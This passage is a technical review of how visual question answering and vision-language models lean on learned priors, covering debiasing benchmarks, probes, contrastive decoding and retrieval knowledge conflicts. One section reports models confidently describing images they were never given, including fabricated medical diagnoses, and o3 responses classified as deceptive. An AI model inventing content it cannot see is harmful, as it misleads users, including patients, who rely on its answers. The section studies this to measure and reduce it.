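The debiasing methods should have raised accuracy on rare answers, perhaps at the expense of common ones. They lowered both:

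| Model | Rare answers | Common answers |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| UpDn with a product of experts | 30.8% | 34.5% |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin | 32.2% | 35.9% |
| UpDn with RUBi | 35.7% | 40.8% |
| UpDn with RUBi, keeping the question-only branch | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| LXMERT | 49.8% | 57.7% |

Accuracy fell on both common and rare answers. The gap between them narrowed only because accuracy on common answers fell further, so the narrower gap does not by itself show reduced bias. Keeping RUBi's question-only branch at test time restored the lost accuracy on both kinds of answer. The main model had apparently relied on that branch for some knowledge it needed for rare answers as well as common ones.

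GQA may be an unfavorable setting for these methods. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) also found that methods given the bias in advance scored below plain UpDn on GQA-OOD, while methods that had to identify the bias themselves were more stable. The paper attributes this to GQA's generated questions and balanced training set, which leave much weaker biases than those in VQA-CP. A method designed for a strong prior may overcorrect when the prior is weak. This sensitivity is a weakness because developers rarely know how strong the prior is.

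Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model on annotated lists of the objects in each photograph instead of an object detector's output. Its accuracy was almost the same for rare and common answers, while the other models scored about 30 points below their overall accuracy on the rarest answers. Recognizing objects better may therefore reduce reliance on the prior more than any change to the loss. Reich and Schultz's later results with corrected object descriptions are consistent with this.

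### VQA-CE: shortcuts that combine question and photograph

GQA-OOD, like VQA-CP, defines unusual answers relative to the question. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts that also use the photograph. Both lead authors had worked on RUBi. Their method has four steps:

1. It reduces each training example in VQA v2 to a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detector finds in the photograph, and the answer.
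2. It finds combinations that recur in at least about eight examples.
3. It turns these into rules, such as "what" + "sport" + a racket in the photograph → "tennis", and keeps those that are right at least 30% of the time.
4. It applies the rules to the validation set and collects the questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer.

The tennis rule is right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matches. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the photograph shows a racket in front of a soccer field. The method found about 1.12 million rules, and roughly 90% of them combined words and objects. The final set, VQA-CE (VQA-CounterExamples), has 63,298 questions. Another 147,681 "easy" questions have at least one rule that gives the right answer.

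UpDn scored 76.69% on the easy questions and 33.91% on the counterexamples. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because the counterexamples include fewer yes-or-no questions, which are easier for most models. But some shortcut rules matched the models' behavior exactly. When the question contained "doing" and the photograph contained a man, a surfboard and a hand, UpDn answered "surfing" all 55 times, although this was right only 87% of the time. A question-only model answered "surfing" in 24% of these cases.

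Dancette and colleagues tested seven debiasing methods on UpDn, training each on ordinary VQA v2 data. The table lists six, with each method's change in points from plain UpDn and its accuracy on VQA-CP v2, where plain UpDn scores 39.74%.

| Method | Counterexamples | Easy questions | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | −1.66 | −1.66 | 44.23% |
| Shrestha and colleagues' penalty on every answer | −0.65 | −0.51 | 48.50% |
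| Learned-Mixin +H | +0.35 | −3.57 | 52.05% |
| Learning from Failure | +0.36 | −0.09 | 39.49% |
| CSS with Learned-Mixin +H | +0.45 | −14.61 | 58.95% |
| Random-image penalty | +0.50 | −0.48 | 55.37% |

No method gained more than half a point on the counterexamples, and a method's VQA-CP score was a poor guide to how much accuracy it lost elsewhere. CSS with Learned-Mixin +H, which had the highest VQA-CP score, lost almost 15 points on easy questions. Learning from Failure works without a description of the bias. It trains one network to rely on whatever is easiest to learn, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first gets wrong. It did not improve accuracy on VQA-CP, but it was the only one of the seven methods that did not lower overall accuracy on VQA v2.

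ViLBERT, a model pretrained on photographs and captions, used no debiasing. It scored 39.24% on the counterexamples and 80.50% on the easy questions, beating UpDn by 5.3 and 3.8 points.

### VQA-VS: nine shortcuts at once

Si and colleagues built VQA-VS (VQA with Varying Shortcuts) to test whether a method that removes one shortcut also removes others. The training set is a random 70% of the VQA v2 training and validation data, with its natural priors. Each of the nine test sets collects the rare answers for a different cue, such as the question type, a keyword ("grass" suggests "green"), an object in the photograph, or a combination of these.

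They chose models by accuracy on ordinary validation data, so nobody could tune a method to the shifted tests. The table gives accuracy on two of the nine sets, the average over all nine, and accuracy on ordinary test data. The last column comes from separate models trained on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | Question type | Keyword | All nine | Ordinary test | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 27.33% | 39.80% | 42.65% | 62.03% | 37.23% |
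| S-MRL with RUBi | 21.79% | 36.32% | 38.73% | 59.09% | 48.08% |
| UpDn | 32.43% | 45.10% | 46.80% | 65.20% | 41.57% |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin +H | 33.36% | 43.97% | 45.85% | 56.89% | 52.01% |
| UpDn with SSL | 31.41% | 43.97% | 45.62% | 64.81% | 57.59% |
| UpDn with LPF, weaker | 29.92% | 43.07% | 45.03% | 62.73% | 52.07% |
| UpDn with LPF, stronger | 28.51% | 41.82% | 43.31% | 54.72% | 55.67% |
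| LXMERT | 36.46% | 51.95% | 53.70% | 72.21% | 47.19% |

SSL trains on questions paired with the wrong photographs, and LPF (Language-Prior Feedback) gives less weight to frequent training examples. Every debiasing method raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 but lowered average accuracy over the nine sets. Making LPF stronger raised its accuracy on VQA-CP and lowered it on every other set.

The question-type column is the strongest evidence against these methods, because it tests the shift they were designed for, but without inverse answer frequencies in training and test. RUBi lost 5.5 points there. Learned-Mixin +H gained 0.9 points but lost 8.3 on ordinary data. A variant whose bias model used the whole question beat UpDn by less than a point on the sets involving keywords, but did not beat it on the question-type set. These methods seem to help, if at all, only against the cue their designers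 chose.

The second fault also affected how SSL compared with UpDn. When Si and colleagues chose models by accuracy on the shifted test sets, SSL beat UpDn by 0.24 points. When they chose by ordinary validation data, it trailed UpDn by 1.18. The nine sets are not independent, though. For example, 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the object-based set.

### Pretrained models and reordered questions

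LXMERT beat every UpDn-based model on all nine VQA-VS sets, but scored below the debiased models on VQA-CP. In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues found the same weakness in two other pretrained transformers, ViLBERT and ALBEF. These models' accuracy was between 22 and 26 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2, even for a version of ALBEF pretrained on 14 million images. For CF-VQA, a debiased model, the difference was about 10 points. The researchers concluded that building in an assumption about the bias helped more than using a transformer or pretraining on more data.

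This conclusion holds for VQA-CP, but the comparison shares the benchmark's faults. Each difference is between two copies of a model trained on different data, and CF-VQA's subtraction favors answers that were rare in training. A method that reverses the prior would also produce a small difference. The transformers' large losses are easier to interpret because nobody had adapted those models to the split. They show that pretraining does not stop a model from learning a strong prior in its training data.

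Agrawal and colleagues also trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, a setup with no deliberately constructed shift for a method to exploit. The models always scored at least 5.3 points lower than models trained on the test dataset's own training data. Some errors came from priors. A model trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" when the correct answer was "1", and a model trained on the Visual Genome dataset answered "helmet" for a skateboarder who wore nothing on his head. Other errors occurred because the test questions were worded differently. Models that had learned from questions such as "What animal...?" often failed to name a dog when the question was "What is on the leash?" Human raters accepted many answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

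Even a change in word order can raise a VQA-CP score. In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) moved the question type to the end of each training question, turning "what color is the flower?" into "the flower what color is?", but tested the models on normally worded questions. LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 43.29% to 53.66% without any debiasing method. They suggest that the new order weakened the link between the opening words and the answer.

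Most of the gain was again on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 46.37% to 75.21%. On "other" questions it rose by 1.88 points. A question-only model, which never sees the photograph, gained 6.43 points overall from the same change, so the reordering produced some gain without improving grounding. Only LXMERT's small gain on "other" questions looks like better use of the photograph. Peng and colleagues measured a 0.33-point drop in in-distribution accuracy, but they used a retrained copy, so the true drop is unknown.

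### Which fixes lasted

Methods that rely on a known question bias worked well only when the test reversed that bias. On natural data, they gained at most about a point on answers that were rare for their question type, and they often reduced accuracy on everything else. Methods that detect the bias automatically did less harm, but their gains were also tiny. Training on contrasting pairs of examples looks more promising, because gradient supervision improved accuracy in both settings, though only by about 1.4 points. The later comparisons above did not test MUTANT, the most successful method of this general kind on VQA-CP.

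Pretraining gave much larger gains on natural shifts, but it also raised ordinary accuracy, so the gap between the two hardly changed. On VQA-VS, the pretrained model LXMERT's average accuracy over the nine shifted sets was 18.5 points below its ordinary accuracy, and UpDn's was 18.4 points below. On GQA-OOD, LXMERT's accuracy was 7.9 points lower on rare answers than on common ones, and UpDn's was 7.0 points lower.

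Researchers have continued to use VQA-CP despite these findings. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.33% with LXMERT. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes the two VQA-CP datasets as the main benchmarks for bias in VQA. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, observe that recent methods that also target visual bias owe their overall gains entirely to counting questions. Their method trains separate bias models for counting, yes-or-no and other questions, and they acknowledge that it lowers accuracy on VQA v2.

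Newer models have reduced the gap on at least one of the natural tests. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) trained PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model from Google, on VQA v2. It scored 86.29% on the validation set and 71.73% on the VQA-CE counterexamples, a gap of 14.6 points, compared with 29.6 for UpDn. (Its 86.21% on VQA-CP is not comparable with the other VQA-CP scores here, because it was trained on VQA v2, so the priors did not change between training and testing.) No debiasing method in Dancette and colleagues' comparison improved accuracy on the counterexamples by nearly as much, but PaliGemma-3B still got more than a quarter of them wrong.

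## Vision-language models after large-scale pretraining

The models in the earlier VQA experiments learned their priors mostly from one dataset, whose answers researchers could count. A current vision-language model (VLM) has usually acquired much of its prior before its first question about an image. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes three main parts of such a model: an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connector that converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model itself, which combines them with the question and writes the answer. The language model has already learned from huge amounts of text, so it may expect a peacock to have two legs even if no training question asked about peacocks.

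Researchers can't re-split the pretraining text to change the priors, as they did for VQA-CP. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, note that the training frequencies behind particular models are unavailable. But researchers can estimate a model's prior for a question by asking it without the image.

### Descriptions of missing images

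A model asked about an image it wasn't given should say that the image is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. OpenAI classified 87% of the responses from o3, its previous reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. During training, OpenAI had given gpt-5-thinking requests with important content missing, such as an image, and rewarded it for saying that it could not do the task.

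Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found much higher rates on a broader test. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from X-rays to street scenes, but supplied no images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

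These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. The two groups used different questions and criteria, and Asadi and colleagues ran some models with little or no reasoning. OpenAI's test also closely resembles GPT-5's training, so the model may have learned to detect a missing chart more reliably than a missing X-ray. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Diseases were more common among its answers than normal findings and refusals combined, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails, a user could therefore receive a detailed diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

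*Mirage Probes* (2026) suggests that two processes produce such answers. In one, the model behaves as though its internal activations contained an image, and in the other, it answers from the statistics of the text. Removing telltale wording from the questions may help with the second but probably not the first.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues report that four frontier models also scored well without images, keeping 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. The table shows three of the models on three of the benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (college-level questions from many subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medical questions) and MicroVQA (questions about microscope images). The accuracies without images come from the paper's counts of correct answers.

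| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | "Cleaned" questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
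| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

By these counts, the models kept between 47% and 75% of their accuracy, so the headline average does not hold for every model and benchmark. The share kept also includes lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, another of the six benchmarks, has only yes-or-no questions in this test, so a model that scores 70% with the scan and guesses at random without it would keep 71% of its accuracy. But on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, where each question has five options, random guessing would score 20%. That is less than half of the scores without images on MedXpertQA-MM, and less than half of most such scores on MicroVQA.

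The last column shows accuracy on "cleaned" benchmarks, from which the researchers removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark. Three models guessing independently at random would remove 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of five-option questions, so many of the removed questions may well require the image. Because all three models guessed wrong on every remaining question, the cleaned benchmarks, like VQA-CP, are harsher than ordinary data.

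A model's score without images also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it simply asked the question. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by explicitly asking models to guess, and this result suggests that this method misses some of them.

Asadi and colleagues built a blind baseline much like those of the VQA era by fine-tuning a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat every frontier model in the comparison on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model can read an X-ray. The result doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays, though,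 because they may not have learned the benchmark's regularities.

### Eleven models, one set of images

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images fixed and varied the questions. They took 540 images and their original questions from 21 public benchmarks, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. Gemini wrote three with help from the original question or from simpler questions about the image, and the fourth from the image alone.

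All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Compared with the original questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 64.6% to 31.6% and GPT-5 mini's from 61.1% to 33.3%. The best score on these questions, 42.0%, came from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The researchers also withheld the images from six open models:

| Model | Original question, with image | Original question, no image | Question from image alone, with image | Question from image alone, no image |
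|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Singla and colleagues attribute much of the drop in scores from the original questions to the new ones to models relying on the wording, but their own control makes this doubtful. Without the image, models scored only 2 to 5 points higher on the original wording than on the new wording, but with the image they scored 25 to 40 points higher. The new questions are probably just harder. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for the new questions.

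Accuracy without images is much lower here than in *Mirage*, partly because the models had to write an answer to the new questions instead of choosing from a few options. A low score without the image doesn't show that a model ignores its prior, because a model that answers every question from its prior will score close to zero if the prior is usually wrong.

### ViSiP-Bench: measuring each model's own prior

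In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of images that contradict common expectations. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models they tried answered 114.

ViSiP-Bench has 4,500 image-question pairs, each with four possible answers. The scenes are rare but real, such as a square watermelon, because impossible scenes would also test how a model reasons about the impossible. Some images are photographs from the web, and others come from image generators.

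Earlier benchmarks assumed that all models share the same expectations, but Ma and colleagues found that different models' priors agreed less than 80% of the time. They therefore ask each model every question without the image first. If the model happens to choose the correct answer, they drop the question for that model. On the remaining questions, they measure

prior adherence rate = cases in which the model repeats its no-image answer / all remaining cases.

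| Model | Prior adherence | Accuracy on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.2% | 28.8% |

Even GPT-5.5 repeated the answer it had given without the image on about a quarter of the questions. These repeats make up 87% of its errors. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, only a third would match its no-image answer. GPT-5.5 makes fewer errors than Qwen3-VL-8B, but the share that repeat the no-image answer is almost the same for both models.

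In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models mostly adhered less to their priors, although the researchers conclude that larger models are no better at resisting them. Prior adherence fell with size in all six open model families, except for a rise of 0.15 points between the two largest InternVL3 models. The conclusion fits some categories of question better. The researchers also measured how far the image changed the odds of the correct answer. Larger models had more answers whose odds changed strongly, but the share whose odds barely changed did not shrink to match.

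*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) describes a similar problem with well-known visual illusions. Many models still gave the answer that fits the familiar version after the illusions were edited to change the correct answer.

### Failing to see and failing to use

A model that says a three-legged peacock has two legs may not have detected the third leg, or may have detected it and answered "two" anyway. Prior adherence is the same in both cases. To try to tell them apart, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to extract a piece of information from the model's internal activations.

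*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open VLMs with direct readouts from their own vision encoders. The six tasks included estimating depth and matching points between images. The VLMs did much worse than the readouts, often close to chance. Probes recovered the information about equally well at every layer, so it had not been lost before the model answered. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector. In these tasks, the VLMs' main problem was using the visual information they had.

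Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about, then examined 83 cases in which the blur barely changed one model's output probabilities. Probes on the encoders of six VLMs distinguished blurred from clear images with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of the cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks because chance accuracy for the probe is 50% and detecting blur does not require knowing the answer. The selection of cases also favored unchanged answers, some of which were right. On one benchmark, among the fifth of questions where blurring mattered least, Qwen3-VL got only 10.5% wrong.

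In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of normal and edited images, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. The model counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

They then examined edited images for which the model had answered with the usual number. In 49.8% of these cases, a probe at at least one middle layer gave the correct number a probability above one half. The share was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the usual number became dominant.

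To test what affected the answer, Zhou and colleagues ran the smaller model on the normal image and replaced its activations at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time, with those from the edited image. Replacements in the early and middle layers had almost no effect. At layer 27 of 36, the effect more than tripled, and the attention step caused most of the increase. Even at the final layer, the replacement raised the score of the correct number relative to the usual one by only 0.30 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35, so the visual evidence reached the output but was usually far too weak to change the answer.

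Probes can mislead because a classifier may extract information that the model cannot use. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) says researchers should compare probe accuracy with control tasks, which show how much the probe can learn on its own. It also warns against reading too much into a gap that disappears when researchers correct for a general bias in the model's answers.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked the model directly instead. Their task is to complete a caption such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a photograph in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. The text alone suggests "volleyball". They break the task into four stages:

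1. Is soccer being played in the image?
2. Are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
3. Are the women playing volleyball, and are the men playing soccer?
4. Which word completes the caption?

A model that passes the first three stages and still writes "volleyball" has apparently recognized the evidence but failed to use it. This was rare. When the five small models passed all three stages, they completed 89.9% to 98.3% of the captions correctly. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the text strongly favored a wrong word, although some of these groups had fewer than 60 cases.

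Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing what they described, for example from "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". This sometimes changed the model's answer even though the model still passed the first three stages. The researchers chose these examples to show that such cases exist, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the cases are.

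Far more of the biased errors involved a failure at the third stage. In four of the models, only 16% to 30% of the cases in which the model kept its wrong text-only answer passed this stage, compared with 53% to 61% of those in which the image corrected the answer. The models often agreed both that the women were playing soccer and that they were playing volleyball. But a tendency to say "yes" would produce the same pattern, because the correct answer is always "yes" in the first two stages and "no" in the third. Early VQA models showed this tendency on questions beginning "Do you see a".

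The studies therefore support both explanations. Some models have usable visual information that barely affects their answers, but models that correctly answer a few simple questions about an image usually also get the final answer right. Many of the remaining errors may come from misunderstanding who is doing what.

### Contrastive decoding

If a model gives its visual evidence too little weight, one remedy is to increase that weight when it answers. *Contrastive decoding* runs the model twice, with and without the image, and combines the scores that it gives each possible answer before they become probabilities:

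score(a) = (1 + α) × z(a | image, question) − α × z(a | question).

Here z is the model's score for answer a, and α sets the strength of the correction. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) uses a distorted image in the second run instead of no image. PAI, a related method, subtracts the scores produced by a text-only run and also increases the model's attention to the image.

Suppose the photograph shows a black plate and α is 1:

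| | White | Black | Probability of "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the image | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Score with the image | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Combined score | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 82% |

The prior favors "white" by 2.5, and the photograph reduces this lead by 2.0. The formula counts the photograph's contribution twice and the prior once, so "black" wins by 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. Unlike a product of experts, which trains the main model to leave the prior out, contrastive decoding keeps the prior and amplifies whatever the image adds. This helps if the model gave the image too little weight. If the model already weighed the image correctly, the method gives it too much weight, and a shadow on a white plate could change the answer to "black".

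Ma and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen3-VL-8B. They reported accuracy on general benchmarks, shown in the last two columns, only for the methods that involve training.

| Method | Prior adherence | Accuracy, ViSiP-Bench | MMMU-Pro | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 51.3% | 55.9% | 71.5% |
| Prompt to focus on the image | 40.6% | 53.0% | – | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.7% | 43.1% | – | – |
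| VCD | 39.2% | 55.5% | – | – |
| PAI | 39.0% | 55.2% | – | – |
| Post-hoc | 32.1% | 61.9% | 41.9% | 53.1% |
| NaPO | 37.1% | 57.3% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| MAPS | 35.1% | 59.0% | 56.8% | 71.7% |

Contrastive decoding raised accuracy by about four points, while asking the model to reason step by step lowered it by eight. But the prior is wrong in every scored question, so the test has the same weakness as VQA-CP. A simple rule could keep Qwen3-VL-8B's answer when it differs from the model's no-image answer, and otherwise pick one of the other three options at random. This rule would score 51.3% + 42.7% / 3 = 65.5%, more than any method in the table, but it would be useless on ordinary images. Without results on ordinary images for the same model, we can't tell whether the gain from contrastive decoding just reflects a general preference for unexpected answers.

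Two of the training methods lowered scores on MMMU-Pro and RealWorldQA. Post-hoc, which penalizes answers that the model also favors for an empty image, lowered them by 14 and 18 points, respectively. NaPO, which trains the model to prefer answers grounded in the image to those driven by priors, lowered each score by about six points.

MAPS (Model-Aware Prior Softening), Ma and colleagues' method, kept its accuracy on both. It finds questions for which the model, without an image, gives one answer a probability above 90%. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes true sentences about rare exceptions, and the model is fine-tuned on them. This training uses no images, so it seems to weaken the prior rather than improve how the model reads a picture. Claude also helped create the benchmark's scenarios in a similar way, though the researchers kept the two sets of content separate. A control trained on the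 same number of true sentences about ordinary things would show how much of the gain depends on the exceptions.

### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for answering visual questions correctly. Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same question about an image.
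2. Each answer earns 0.7 for being correct and 0.3 for having the required format.
3. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If all eight answers have the right format and two are correct, the rewards are 1.0 for those two and 0.3 for the other six, and the average is 0.475. The correct answers are 0.525 above the average, and the wrong ones are 0.175 below it.

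The researchers trained a separate version for each of the four kinds of new question. Accuracy on 100 held-out images rose by 17 to 27 points, for example from 21.5% to 39.3% on questions written from the image alone. On 200 questions from other sources, accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%.

The training helped, but these gains do not show that it made the model rely more on the image. The reward is the same whether a correct answer comes from the image or from a guess, as was the loss for the early VQA models. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format. They did not test the trained versions without images or repeat the training with mismatched images. Either control would help to separate better perception from better guessing. A reward for perception itself would have to depend on what the image contains.

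OpenAI specifically rewarded GPT-5 during training for admitting when a task is impossible. The fall from 87% to 9% shows that a model can learn to report a missing chart, but not that it relies more on a chart when it has one.

### Examples in the prompt

A third approach leaves the model unchanged and adds examples to the prompt. Wang and colleagues show a model several images with questions and correct answers, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5" and a parrot with the answer "2". They then ask about the three-legged peacock. If the model now answers correctly, it could probably count the legs before it saw the examples.

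The tests covered counting, color, shape, direction and spatial relations, using 650 ordinary images and 510 that contradict the prior. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on the contradictory images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the contradictory images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Models from four other families, also with about 32 billion parameters, improved by 11.5 to 30.3 points over both kinds of image combined.

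This study used several controls that earlier work lacked. The same model answered questions about ordinary images and about images that contradicted the prior, so a method that merely reversed the prior would have lost accuracy on the ordinary ones. The researchers balanced the answers in the examples wherever possible, so the model could not gain by copying the most frequent one. They also generated or regenerated the ordinary images with the same tool as the contradictory ones, so an image's style did not reveal its type.

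In another experiment, Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of a model's image representation that stood for the prior, such as "peacock", without giving the model any examples. This improved accuracy more than blocking the same number of random parts, on all five tasks and in both models they tested. For Qwen3-VL 32B, it raised counting accuracy by 14.2 points. The comparison with random parts resembles the random-cue control that HINT and SCR failed.

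The examples may still have shifted the model's expectations somewhat, because they mixed ordinary and contradictory images equally where possible, making unusual animals seem common in this test. On ordinary counting images, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 6.3 for the largest one. Wang and colleagues link this loss to unreliable counting. When they asked for counts of 8 to 16 simple shapes, examples did not consistently help, and they lowered accuracy for some numbers. That test did not involve animals or priors about them, so the errors point to a weakness in counting itself.

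Singla and colleagues also report gains of 8.0 to 18.5 points from examples when their type matched the type of question. But the examples were other questions about the same image, with their correct answers. These answers can supply facts that the model would otherwise have had to find in the image, so the gains don't show that it used the image better.

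## Documents that contradict what the model remembers

Many assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search component finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the language model answers. This lets the model report facts that changed after its training. It also creates *knowledge conflicts*, in which the supplied evidence contradicts the model's parametric memory.

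The standard experiment is a swapped-evidence test:

1. Ask the model a question without a document and record its answer.
2. Take a passage that answers the question, change the answer in it, and ask again with the passage in the prompt.
3. Count how often the model repeats its own answer, gives the document's answer or gives neither.

Researchers often summarize the counts as

memorization ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + document answers).

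If 30 of 100 responses repeat the remembered answer, 50 follow the document and 20 do neither, the ratio is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. It leaves out the other 20 responses, although many of them are mistakes that the conflict caused.

### The early disagreement

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, fine-tuned T5, a language model, to answer questions from retrieved passages. They then took questions it had answered correctly, replaced names, dates and numbers in the passages, and tested it again. In one example, the altered passage reads "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917", but the model still answers that the country fought Germany.

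The model rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It kept the old one in up to 20% of cases after training on questions from Google searches, and in up to 75% after training on questions about news. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gives a single figure of 47% for this experiment, but the results varied widely. On questions like those in training, the memorization ratio rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

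The ratio was also higher when the training passages were less relevant. Longpre and colleagues had trained the model on whatever passages the search component returned, and these often lacked the answer. A model trained this way can lower its loss more reliably by recalling answers than by reading the passages, much as early VQA models could by relying on the wording of the question.

By contrast, a 2022 study described in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) found that models with a good search component and several passages relied almost entirely on the passages.

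Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped names had made the altered passages easy to detect. For example, a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument still points to Washington. They asked eight models to answer each question and give supporting background, then used ChatGPT to write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. A separate classifier checked that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer when given its own background text.

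When all the evidence contradicted what the models remembered, the memorization ratio on questions about people, places and works was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Both models had mostly kept their own answers when the researchers merely swapped a name.

Adding a passage that agreed with the model's memory raised the ratio to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the label is doubtful. Under Bayes' rule, two equally reliable passages that support different answers cancel out, so a reader who already had a view should keep it. The effect of passage order is harder to justify. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second.

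Both of these experiments mainly counted how often the model followed each source, not whether that source was correct. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models accepted a wrong document over a correct memory, and how often they kept a wrong memory over a correct document. They used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and altered the answers in the documents to varying degrees. Numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and a name such as Bob Green became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

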